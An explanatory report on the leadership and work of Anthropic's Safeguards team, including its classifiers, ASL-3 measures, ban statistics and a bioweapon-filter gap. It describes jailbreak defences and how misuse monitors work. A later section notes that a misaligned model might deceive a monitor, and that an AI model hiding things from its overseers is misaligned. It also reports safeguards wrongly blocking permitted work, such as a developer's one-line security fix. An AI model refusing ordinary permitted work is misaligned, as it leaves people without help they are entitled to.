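# Who leads Anthropic's Safeguards team, formerly Trust and Safety

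## What the Safeguards team is and how its name changed

Dave Orr leads the Safeguards team at Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. Vinay Rao led the team before him, first as Head of Trust and Safety and then, after the team was renamed, as Head of Safeguards.

The latest evidence that Orr leads the team is his own profile on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the discussion forum LessWrong. On 17 September 2026 it still listed him as "Anthropic Safeguards lead". People forget to update such profiles, so this is good evidence but not proof, though no report of a successor has surfaced since. In March 2026 the Ukrainian news site Hvylya also called him "Anthropic's head of safeguards", but it was apparently retelling another outlet's reporting, so Orr's own description carries more weight.

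### Trust and safety work, and what an AI model changes

"Trust and safety" is the technology industry's usual name for work against abuse of a company's products. The people who do it write rules for users, look for violations and decide how to respond. What counts as abuse depends on the product, as the earlier jobs of Anthropic's own staff suggest. Colleen Mearn, who runs enforcement and operations within Safeguards, wrote policies and content moderation procedures at the audio app Clubhouse. Before that, she led YouTube's policy and enforcement on dangerous content and medical misinformation, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *Colleen Reding Mearn*. Jacob Klein, the head of threat intelligence, came from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. His teams there covered threat investigations, data science, operations and product policy, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob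 Klein*.

A video site decides whether to keep up material that its users supply, but Anthropic can step in much earlier because Claude writes its own answers. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's fullest public account of the team, Safeguards staff help to decide how a model should behave while other teams are still training it. They worked with ThroughLine, an organisation that specialises in online crisis support, on how Claude should respond to people who bring up self-harm, and passed what they learned to the training team. They wanted Claude to handle such conversations with some nuance instead of refusing to talk. After release, the team can still alter individual answers during a conversation. If its systems detect that a user may be trying to produce spam or malware, they can add to the system prompt, which contains the model's standing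 instructions. In a few kinds of case, they can stop the answer altogether.

Abuse is also harder to see, because any viewer can report a video that breaks YouTube's rules, whereas a conversation with Claude normally has one human reader, who may be the abuser. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes one response, a tool that groups conversations by topic and leaves out private details so that staff can look for patterns without reading everything. In late September 2024, Anthropic identified and removed a network of automated accounts that used similar prompts to generate spam for search engines. The pattern across the accounts broke the rules, although no single conversation did.

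Anthropic also has to ask whether its model could help someone build a weapon, a question that a trust and safety team at a rental marketplace rarely faces. It tests for uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with AI than without it. These tests cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and Anthropic runs them with government bodies and private companies. New features can raise milder risks. Before it launched computer use, a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, Anthropic concluded from its tests that spammers could use it to produce and spread more spam, so it built new detection methods and a way to switch the feature off for suspicious accounts.

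### What the team does

The Safeguards team has five main jobs. It writes the usage policy and tests new models against it before release. Once customers are using a model, the team runs the systems that detect violations, and it enforces the rules with measures ranging from warnings to account closures. Its threat intelligence staff investigate the most serious misuse, including who is behind it, how they work and what they want, and publish some of their findings. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, according to its Transparency Hub, the part of its website where it reports on its safety practices.

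The *usage policy* is Anthropic's published set of rules for what customers may do with Claude. It covers subjects such as child safety, elections and cybersecurity, and gives more detailed guidance for industries such as healthcare and finance. Anthropic prohibits, for example, incitement to hatred, misleading fundraising emails for political campaigns, and reselling access to Claude without permission. The policy applies to customers, while what Claude will write depends on its training, which other teams carry out with advice from Safeguards.

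A *classifier* is a smaller AI model that reads prompts and answers and flags or blocks prohibited content. Anthropic makes its classifiers by giving Claude models a special prompt or extra training on that one task. It can run several at once, each checking for a particular kind of harm, while the user talks to the main model. Together they have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, so they must be cheap to run.

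They must also leave ordinary users alone, which has proved difficult. Anthropic found in 2024 that its classifiers sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their résumés, because résumés contain personal information. They also flagged questions about combat statistics from players of the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons. The classifiers also sometimes missed prohibited material when a user asked Claude to translate it.

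Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the same trade-off in defending against universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. The prototype held up against thousands of hours of attempts by human testers, but it refused too many harmless requests. An updated version was about as robust in synthetic tests, increased refusals by 0.38%, and required moderately more computing.

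*ASL-3*, short for AI Safety Level 3, is a stricter set of protections under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's framework for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic must move to a higher level when a model reaches certain capability thresholds, or when Anthropic cannot yet show that the model is far enough below them. Anthropic says the ASL-3 deployment measures target misuse, in particular help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The security controls are meant to stop anyone stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

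Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, as a precaution, for Claude Opus 4. The company had not determined that the model needed this level of protection, but could not rule it out because Opus 4 had done much better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on the key tests. The deployment measures focus on universal jailbreaks, which the classifier research had addressed a few months earlier.

### The neighbouring teams

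Several other groups at Anthropic work on safety or security, and their names do not make the boundaries obvious.

- **Alignment Science** studies risks that come from the model itself. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, describes the alignment team's subject as "AI model risks" and names Jan Leike, formerly head of safety research at OpenAI, as the manager of a recent recruit.
- **The Frontier Red Team** examines what the most advanced models can do and tries to work out the worst that could follow, from cyberattacks to biological threats. Logan Graham leads it, and still did in July 2026, when he called for common safety standards across the industry, as Revell (2026), in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, reported for Fox Business.
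- **Security** protects the company's own systems. In Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer*, a job advertisement, the work includes security infrastructure and secure ways of developing software.

Biological weapons illustrate how the teams divide the work. The Frontier Red Team would naturally study whether Claude could give real help with one. Safeguards tries to keep customers from getting that help. Security has to prevent a thief from copying the model and running it without the protections. Alignment Science would be more concerned with a model that tried to do harm without a human asking it to.

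The teams' work overlaps. Anthropic said on its Transparency Hub in July 2026 that Safeguards works with outside experts to test in depth the subjects its usage policy covers. For research on risks that have not yet appeared, such as AI systems that carry out AI research unaided, it pointed readers to the blogs of the Frontier Red Team and Alignment Science. But several parts of Anthropic evaluate models for dangerous capabilities, and the company's 2025 account of Safeguards includes uplift testing among that team's evaluations. Not everyone who works on Safeguards is in a department of that name. For example, Anthropic listed its *Product Manager, Safeguards* job under product management, although the holder would decide how to build protections into Claude's website, its API and the versions that outside cloud companies sell.

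The Safeguards Research Team is the clearest case of overlap. Anthropic introduced it in 2025 on the Alignment Science blog and said it would study jailbreak resistance, automated testing and ways to monitor for both misuse and misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend). The team was to work closely with Anthropic's "broader Safeguards organization", which builds deployment infrastructure, implements safety mechanisms and maintains user policies.

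Mrinank Sharma led this research group but did not hold the post that Rao and Orr have held. His title has caused some confusion. When he resigned, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East ran the headline *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, though the article itself correctly describes him as head of the safeguards *research* team.

### From Trust and Safety to Safeguards

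Anthropic was still using the old name at the end of 2024. In September 2024, it advertised for an Enforcement Lead "on the Trust and Safety team", who would belong to the Policy Enforcement group and work with the Product Policy group. The company's *Clio* article of 12 December 2024 said that "our Trust and Safety team" could review clusters of conversations for likely violations. Job advertisements still used the name in January 2025. A job board listed Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Trust & Safety* (2025) with a posting date of 22 January, and *Machine Learning Engineer, Trust & Safety* was open to applicants on 30 January, with a deadline of 21 February.

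The new name appears on 3 February 2025, when Anthropic credited the work in *Constitutional Classifiers* to the "Anthropic Safeguards Research Team". This was only a research group, so the credit doesn't show what the much larger enforcement side was called at the time. The Transparency Hub page of 27 February matters more, because there Anthropic wrote that its "Safeguards Team" designs and runs the detection and monitoring behind the usage policy, the job it had given to Trust and Safety in December. By 14 March it was advertising for a policy analyst under the new name (*Safeguards Policy Analyst*, 2025), and the same advertisement was on a second job board on 5 April.

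The change therefore most likely fell between 30 January and 27 February 2025. Job boards copy advertisements and leave them up after the employer changes the original, so the January listings are weaker evidence than Anthropic's own pages. Those pages alone give a wider range for the enforcement team, from 12 December 2024 to 27 February 2025.

The old name still appeared in January 2026. One version of Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards* had the new title but used the phrase "trust and safety software engineer" in its text. That month, the company listed a job with the same title under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)", perhaps for applicants who knew the field by its usual name. Anthropic had a practical reason to keep using the phrase, because it still recruited from the trust and safety profession. For the analyst's post, it wanted people with a background in the field who knew about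 elections, influence operations or fraud. The team still had its new name in July 2026, when the company published an opening for a child safety specialist, *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Child Safety* (2026).

Anthropic does not appear to have announced or explained the change. The research team it introduced publicly in 2025 was a new group, not a renamed one. *Building safeguards for Claude*, published in August 2025, describes the whole of Safeguards at length but does not mention an earlier name.

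Anthropic may have chosen the name because the team's work bore directly on what the company calls safeguards. It describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as a matter of "implementing safeguards which are proportional to the identified risks", and its report on ASL-3 calls the protections against misuse "deployment safeguards". This is an inference from the wording, and Anthropic may have had another reason.

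A change of leadership does not explain the new name, because Rao led the team both before and after the renaming. The Org's *Vinay Rao*, an entry on a website that publishes company organisation charts, lists him as Head of Trust and Safety from September 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Vinay Rao*, a contributor's biography, gives his former title as Head of Safeguards. Orr took over in the summer of 2025, some months after the renaming.

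## The heads of the team: Vinay Rao and Dave Orr

### Vinay Rao

According to The Org, Rao became Head of Trust and Safety in September 2023, a month after he left Google. Neither Anthropic nor Rao seems to have publicly confirmed these dates. The Org's entry is partly out of date. It lists Rao as "Advisor at Anthropic" in the headline but as the current head of the team in the text below, perhaps because he stayed on as an adviser after giving up the post and only the headline changed. The entry also says that he started at Google in January 2007, in a job that included fighting fraud. That fits the eighteen years of safety work that the non-profit ROOST, his next employer after Anthropic, credited him with in July 2025.

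Before that he was an engineer. He has a doctorate in applied mechanics from Stanford, and he did oil field research at Schlumberger and modelled semiconductors at Synopsys. He worked at Google until 2015 and returned as a director in June 2018. He was also risk lead at the payments company Stripe and head of trust and safety at Airbnb. The Org gives no dates for those two jobs, but they would fit between his two periods at Google. Tech Policy Press names YouTube, which Google owns, as his last employer before Anthropic, so he was probably a director there. He led YouTube's analytics, detection work and reporting on regulatory compliance.

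Rao therefore had experience with spam, payment fraud and abuse of online marketplaces long before his work involved biological weapons. At Anthropic he led the development of detection and enforcement systems. ROOST describes his remit there as all harms "from catastrophic to agentic", where "agentic" refers to AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The removal of the spam network and the account bans of late 2024 both happened during his tenure, if The Org has his starting date right. How much he contributed to either is unknown.

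Rao seems to have said little in public about the job while he held it. His clearest remark came when he joined ROOST, when he said that even established companies have built their safety systems under the pressure of a recent or imminent risk, and that "there is rarely much time to think deeply and design them". He did not name Anthropic, but an episode there in early 2025 shows how short the time can be. TIME (2026) reported that members of the Frontier Red Team were at a conference that February when they learned that results from a controlled trial suggested a forthcoming version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. They went back to a hotel room, turned a bed on its side to use as a desk, and worked for hours, but still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days until it was satisfied. The episode is only an illustration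 of Rao's point, because it concerned the release of a model and a different team did the analysis.

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) builds free software that other organisations can use against abuse, including Osprey, for responding to abuse in real time, and Coop, for child safety. ROOST's *Meet Our Team* lists Rao as chief technology officer. In *Building Safety Infrastructure in the Open*, an essay ROOST published on 12 February 2026, Rao wrote that attackers now use AI to work on a larger scale, vary their methods and reverse-engineer defences. He also called the systems that catch abuse "full of trade-offs" and said that anyone who builds them in the open has to be honest about that. One trade-off that follows from his description of attackers is that they can read open-source code too.

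### The handover in 2025

Rao had left the post by 17 July 2025, the date ROOST gives for its announcement that he was joining, which described him as "previously Head of Safeguards at Anthropic". This is good evidence, since it comes from his new employer and quotes him. Because he was Head of Safeguards, he must still have been in charge when the team took that name in the winter of 2024–25. He could have left at any point between then and the announcement.

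The evidence for Orr's arrival is a recruitment post on LessWrong, *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, and the discussion below it. In one comment, the new leader of the Safeguards team says that he joined "a few weeks ago" and previously worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The writer is clearly Orr, because a former colleague in the same discussion calls him Dave and is sad to see him leave, and Orr's own profile lists the same two jobs.

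Orr did not give his start date. His post mentions ASL-3 as already active for Claude Opus 4, so he wrote it after that model's release in May 2025 and cannot have joined much before then. By March 2026 TIME was calling him Anthropic's head of safeguards. The best estimate for his start is the summer of 2025, because Rao had left by mid-July and the post describes ASL-3 as a recent change that applied to Opus. If so, the ASL-3 protections were already in place when Orr took over. He wrote that "we triggered" them, but he was speaking for the company. Rao may still have been in charge in May, depending on when he left.

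Nobody has publicly identified an interim head, and there may not have been one, since the gap could have been as short as a few days.

### Dave Orr

Orr came to Anthropic from Google DeepMind, a laboratory that builds models like Claude, whereas Rao had spent his career on fraud and platform abuse. Stanford Law School's *David Orr*, a conference speaker's page, gives his title at DeepMind as Director of Engineering for AI Safety and Alignment. The biography on the same page must be older, because it describes him as a Google product manager who teaches computers to understand human languages. He had also founded a startup, invested in others and done research on internet search. His Stanford degree is in symbolic systems, which combines computing with the study of language and the mind.

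He gave risk as his main reason for moving, writing that he was "really worried about the world as AI continues to get more powerful" and could not pass up a chance to help. He also praised Anthropic's sense of mission and how openly the company shared information with its staff, and said he disliked only his new commute. These remarks appeared under an advertisement for jobs on his own team, which gave him a reason to be positive, and he admitted that there could be "some honeymoon effect".

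The post describes what he thought was hard about the job. Anthropic's classifiers ran on every turn of every conversation with Opus, alongside *probes*, small detectors that look for signs of trouble in a model's internal activity. Both had to stop dangerous content and resist jailbreaks without disrupting legitimate work. The post calls the boundary between the two "thin and complicated", especially for cyberattacks. A security engineer checking a server for a particular flaw may ask the same question as an attacker. Students of biology, chemistry and nuclear science also need some of the knowledge that a weapon-maker would look for.

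A filter that reads only the question will therefore block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones. The team combined the question with Claude's response, signals from the customer's account and anything else that might help. A request that looks harmless alone may look suspicious if the customer has spent a week asking for the other parts of the same attack. The extra information helps, but an attacker can open a new account, and an honest researcher's history may also look suspicious. Orr was recruiting machine learning specialists at several levels of seniority to work on this problem, and he did not require a background in safety.

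His other comments on the forum suggest he is wary of neat research results. He has said more than once that findings from small AI models often fail to hold for large ones, which makes much small-model research "not very useful for frontier models". This matters for his team because outside researchers usually have access to smaller models than the ones Anthropic has to protect. He also corrected another user who had written that some troubling behaviour in Anthropic's tests came mainly from a "helpful-only" model, meaning one trained to assist without refusing. Orr replied that it was an earlier version of the model but not a helpful-only one, and that helpful-only models "aren't in wide use even internally".

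### Speed, and whether a pause would work

Orr's best-known remark is in TIME's long profile of Anthropic, published in March 2026. "We're driving down a cliff road. A mistake will kill you," he said, adding that the company was now driving at 75 instead of 25. He meant that the danger wasn't new, but the faster pace left less time to correct an error. In the article, the remark comes straight after a passage about Anthropic's use of Claude to develop more powerful versions of Claude and a prediction by Logan Graham of the Frontier Red Team that the most important events would happen between 2026 and 2030. Without that context, it sounds like a general warning about AI.

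TIME reported that Claude was writing 70% to 90% of the code used to develop future models and that Anthropic was releasing models weeks apart instead of months, which gives some idea of the speed he meant. Each release means another round of testing for Safeguards, and possibly new classifiers. Anthropic told TIME that Claude was also speeding up work on safeguards. On LessWrong, Orr has agreed with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems building other AI systems are among the most important things to watch.

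In 2026 Orr argued that if the leading AI companies paused, many of the companies behind them would slow down too. A common objection to a pause is that others would catch up, in particular the companies that publish open models, which anyone can download and run. Orr thinks that many of these companies keep up largely by *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A company five months behind that trained its model by its own methods could carry on and draw level during a pause, but one equally far behind that distilled its model would have nothing better to copy once the leaders stopped.

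He cautioned that a pause might force the copying companies to solve the hard problems themselves, which could eventually make them serious competitors. He expected this to take more than a few months but did not know how much more, and thought it would depend partly on their access to the best chips. The argument also rests on his belief that open models owe "quite a lot" to distillation, but he gave no measurements to support this. It does not apply to a rival that trains its own frontier models and refuses to pause.

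Amodei, the chief executive, makes some decisions about the limits on Claude. In a dispute with the Pentagon, he decided which parts of the usage policy to defend. In the autumn of 2025 the US Department of Defense began pressing Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of its models. According to TIME, Anthropic agreed to loosen many of the policy's restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei met the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, in February 2026 and again refused to give way. The government then declared the company a supply-chain risk.

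### The dispute over preventing misuse

One reader of the recruitment post thought that most people qualified for the jobs should do something else. The critic thought that preventing misuse of Claude through Anthropic's API, which lets outside software use the model, would reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than work on misalignment would, because misuse was the smaller danger and closer to being solved. The critic also thought Anthropic could prevent only a small part of the misuse. Criminals could use stolen copies of powerful models, or open models, which the critic put 6 to 12 months behind the best ones. Most misuse through APIs would involve other companies' models, and Anthropic's defences would probably not spread to those companies.

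Orr said that he "100%" endorsed work on alignment. He did not argue about which danger was greater and answered only the last point. He said good protections at Anthropic could set off a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be safer, and that he had seen some of this himself while at Google DeepMind: "I was meaningfully influenced by things that Anthropic did." Another reader asked whether Anthropic would keep publishing the research behind its safeguards, which would make them easier to copy. The reply was "We certainly plan to!"

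Orr's testimony deserves some weight because he held a senior safety job at a direct competitor. It also partly answers Dubach's objection in *Two Anthropics* that similar safety frameworks at rival companies do not prove that Anthropic caused them, since all face the same pressure from regulators. Orr was reporting an influence on his own work, which is better evidence than a resemblance between documents. But he did not say what he had copied or changed, and he was recruiting for Anthropic when he praised it.

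Anthropic's own record shows that some safety measures spread less easily than others. In 2023 it promised to pause development of a model if it could not guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company that pauses falls behind its rivals, while one that adds a classifier uses some computing power and annoys a few customers. Rivals are therefore more likely to copy the classifier, which is the kind of work Orr was hiring for.

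The critic's argument is stronger for open models. Anthropic's classifiers run on its own service, so they cannot stop anyone from misusing a model on a private computer. If open models are 6 to 12 months behind, then defences on the best models mostly delay misuse. The delay could still be valuable if governments and companies used it, for example to repair software before attackers everywhere could find the same flaws. Orr's view of distillation suggests a further benefit, although he did not mention it in this exchange. If open models depend on copying, a company that stops others from harvesting its models' answers also slows the progress of open models, while preventing theft of the models themselves is the security team's job.

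Later events give some support to the claim that misuse is closer to a solution. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would at least match the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who report them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company finished on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological weapons classifiers since April. This is progress in a field where Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of success. But finding jailbreaks is easier than preventing them, and the comparison did not cover cyberattacks, where, according to the post, the line was hardest to draw.

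Another commenter defended the team for a different reason, arguing that its work was valuable mainly because its technical methods and policy work might carry over to misalignment. The argument has some merit, because a system that watches for dangerous answers can work the same way whether a malicious user asked for them or the model produced them without being asked, and the Safeguards Research Team's brief covers monitoring for both. But a misaligned model might try to deceive the monitor. Evan Hubinger, who leads a group at Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, told TIME that models "are getting better at hiding things". A classifier that performs well against human attackers could fail against a model with knowledge of how it works. The commenter thought the benefits could be substantial for someone who deliberately worked on the overlap, but still advised people mainly concerned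 about misalignment to choose Alignment Science first, unless they had a particular advantage or an exciting project elsewhere.

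## Who leads policy, enforcement and research within the team

Dave Orr heads the whole team. Other managers run its parts, but only a few of their names are public. Anthropic's rule on child safety is a useful example of how the team divides its work, because the people in charge of writing the rule and those in charge of enforcing it are publicly known.

### Writing and testing a rule

Ryn Linthicum, Anthropic's head of user well-being policy, leads the team that covers child safety, mental health, human trafficking and adult content. ASU+GSV Summit's speaker biography, *Ryn Linthicum*, undated but online in February 2026, adds that Linthicum has a master's degree in clinical psychology and previously led TikTok's global policy team for mental health. On child safety, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, forbids customers to use Claude to sexualise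 minors, groom a child or conceal abuse, even in fiction and role-play.

Linthicum may have a new manager by now. In late August 2026 Anthropic advertised for a *Head of Policy Design, Societal Harms*, at $330,000 to $395,000 a year, to manage the teams for child safety, user well-being, radicalisation, harmful manipulation and election integrity. The first two are Linthicum's subjects. The new head would also decide the most serious and ambiguous cases, and would work with the team that trains Claude's character to decide which limits to build into the model and which ones Safeguards should enforce from outside it.

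Policy staff use Anthropic's Unified Harm Framework to draft rules. They consider five kinds of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal and harm to individual autonomy) and ask how likely a misuse is and how large it could become. Anthropic says the framework is a way to structure discussion and not a formal grading system, so a good deal depends on the judgement of whoever leads each subject.

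Outside specialists in child safety, mental health, terrorism and radicalisation then look for weaknesses in the policy, and the team tests their concerns by giving Claude difficult prompts. The team can address some problems without a new prohibition. During the 2024 US election, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, helped Anthropic identify when Claude might give outdated information. Anthropic responded by adding a banner that directed users asking about voting to sources such as TurboVote.

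Before each release, the team tests whether the new model follows the policy on subjects such as child exploitation and self-harm. The tests include clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations, in which a user can approach a forbidden subject gradually. Claude models grade the answers and people check the grading. If the model does badly, Safeguards can work with the training staff to change the reward model, which scores answers during training, or adjust the system prompt later. Anthropic doesn't say in its account of this process who is in charge of the testing.

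### From detection to a ban

Once the model is in use, Anthropic compares the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of uploaded images with databases of known child abuse material. It also runs a classifier to look for new images, which have no match in the databases. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such cases. Hash matching produced 12,614 of them and the classifier 2,018.

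Few other rules have a database of known violations to check against. For cyberattacks and for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer, the team uses *hierarchical summarisation*, in which a system summarises each interaction, then analyses an account's summaries together to find misuse that no single request would reveal. Anthropic combines these systems with human review, but it has not said how many decisions a person checks before they take effect.

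Colleen Mearn runs enforcement, where analysts specialise by type of harm. Axios' *Help wanted* counted 32 openings at Anthropic in July 2026 for people to prevent dangerous uses of AI, including one for an enforcement analyst for radiological and nuclear harms. Others covered chemicals and explosives, financial scams and cybercrime. Pay was in the middle to upper $200,000s. A spokesperson said the job titles name the exact harm to attract the right experts. The count doesn't include people already doing this work.

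The mildest penalty is a warning. Businesses that use Claude through the API may have thousands of users, so Anthropic bases their warnings on the level of violations across the whole account. A customer who disagrees with a warning can write to Anthropic. To appeal a ban, a user has to log in to the closed account and fill out a form, and the Safeguards team, which also issues the bans, then investigates, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*.

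The number of bans has grown very quickly. Anthropic's Transparency Hub gave these totals in August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

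Bans rose almost eightfold in six months, and the share of appeals that succeeded more than tripled. The team may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or it may have become more willing to reverse its decisions. The ban totals are hard to interpret because someone who signed up from an unsupported country counts the same as someone who wrote malware. Only about 3% of banned users appealed in 2026. Many of the rest may have been spammers with no case, but some probably gave up.

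### What changed in the 2026 usage policy

Anthropic announced a new version of the policy on 8 October 2026 and put it into force on 12 November. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company says most of the changes clarify existing rules and some respond to organised misuse its investigators had found over the previous year. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new texts for the marketing news site PPC Land and found several changes that go further than that.

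The new policy lets Anthropic act with less certainty. The old policy provided for penalties "if we learn that you have violated" the rules, and the new one "if we suspect that you may have". The difference may be small in practice, since a classifier only ever gives the team grounds for suspicion. But the change makes a mistaken ban harder to challenge. All the bans in the table date from before it. Anthropic softened the policy in other ways, adding warnings and limits to the list of penalties and telling users that a blocked answer does not by itself mean they broke a rule.

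A new section brings together rules on deception that were scattered across the policy. It covers fake reviews, fake accounts, hidden sponsorship, and networks of supposedly independent websites meant to influence search results and AI systems' answers. Anthropic also dropped its blanket ban on using personal data to target voters, which gives political campaigns some more freedom, and removed automatically generated news from the list of high-risk uses.

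That list is now much more specific, with eleven areas including medical advice, credit, housing and employment. If a bank uses Claude to recommend whether to refuse a loan, a qualified person must review the recommendation and have the power to change it, and the bank must tell the applicant that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the review for a few decisions that wholly favour the person, such as paying an insurance claim. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) explained that these requirements covered only consumer-facing uses. They now apply to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation, including an employer with an internal tool for ranking job applicants.

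Anthropic also wrote rules for machines that act on Claude's output without human approval. If the equipment could hurt someone, a qualified person must be able to stop it at any time, and limits on properties such as speed and force must not depend on the model.

The change that drew headlines was a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards Claude. Anthropic said the ban was for extreme cases and did not cover ordinary frustration, dark fiction or research. Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, pointed out that Anthropic already had a way to enforce it, because since August 2025 some Claude models have been able to end a conversation as a last resort.

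Anthropic may agree to different limits with certain government bodies if it judges the contract and the protections adequate.

### Cybersecurity and the exemption for professionals

The policy allows people to look for or exploit weaknesses in a computer system only with the owner's permission. A classifier cannot determine who owns the system, so Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives models with fewer blocks to security professionals who prove who they are and what they do.

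The programme had a single level of access until October 2026, when Anthropic divided it into three.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, including writing exploits | Organisations | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays |
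| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | None |

To pass the checks, individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An in-house red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to test them) must document the company's security programme and show that someone with authority approves each test in advance. Anthropic said in October that it also considers whether a government could force an organisation to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Anyone it turns down can reapply after seven days.

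In a September 2026 letter to one customer, Anthropic's Safeguards team said that ransomware development would stay blocked even for approved customers (Anthropic, 2026). The team asked customers to report mistaken blocks on a form so that it could review them and improve the safeguards. According to the programme's page, approved users should expect some of their work to be wrongly blocked.

Mistaken blocks can infuriate people outside the programme. ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November, describes how a senior product engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to look for easy security improvements in his own product. Claude Code found a flaw that needed a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objected to waiting days for an exemption, handing over his passport and giving up control of his data with no guarantee of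 approval. He also pointed out that criminals can use models without safeguards. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open model.

Some of this is out of date or overstated. Anthropic's target in October was seven business days, but by early December it had cut the target for the lowest tier to two. The programme normally requires Anthropic to keep customers' data, but organisations that already have an exemption for its most advanced models can keep that exemption.

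His main complaint is stronger. Anthropic says that nobody needs the programme to review code or patch known issues, and by his account that is what he was doing. If so, the safeguards failed by Anthropic's own standard, and an application form was the wrong remedy. One angry post cannot show how often this happens, but it does reveal a problem that the ban and appeal figures leave out, because a developer who switches to another model never files an appeal.

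Anthropic's pages on the programme do not name a manager for it.

### Mrinank Sharma and the Safeguards Research Team

When Anthropic introduced the Safeguards Research Team in 2025, it named Mrinank Sharma as the leader and listed nine other members, including Jerry Wei and Meg Tong. Anthropic expected the group to test its ideas in real products and learn quickly whether they worked.

Sharma resigned on 9 February 2026 with a public letter. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation and in society at large. At Anthropic, he wrote, "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most." This is a serious criticism for a safety researcher to make of his employer, but in that passage he did not accuse Anthropic of breaking a particular rule, releasing an unsafe model or overruling his team.

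News reports made Sharma's charge narrower and more pointed. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) attributed the pressures to "the safety team", whereas Sharma had written about the organisation. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* quoted the passage in full and got his title right, but described his group as "responsible for keeping AI models safe". It also added its own examples of Anthropic's commercial compromises, such as its work with the Department of Defense, none of which appear in the passage it quoted.

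Orr had the job of deciding what Claude's users may do and who gets banned, and kept it when Sharma quit. Sharma ran a research group that had ten people at its launch, and other staff wrote and enforced the policy. A reader of headlines that called Sharma the safeguards lead would reasonably conclude that the person in Orr's job had quit in protest. Readers could make the same mistake about Logan Graham, whose Frontier Red Team also deals with weapons and cyberattacks but does not police customers.

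Semafor's report, only a few sentences long, included no reply from Anthropic and did not name a successor.

### Eleven months without the biological filters

In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to Claude to help improve it. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these protections, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which quotes the company's risk report at length.

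The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no reviewer would have seen a warning. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many vendors had no screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them.

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams accounted for 757 of these, and nearly all the others came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read all of the remaining 62, along with 30 of the exercises chosen at random, and found a handful with possible harmful uses but no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased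 real-world danger, partly because most conversations were short.

This is reassuring up to a point, but the conclusion depends heavily on Sonnet 5, because any dangerous conversation it missed would not have been among the 62. Anthropic said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". It also corrected its previous risk report, from February, which had overlooked the feedback platforms, and raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's blog post about the document, also highlighted the eleven-month gap and the revised estimate.

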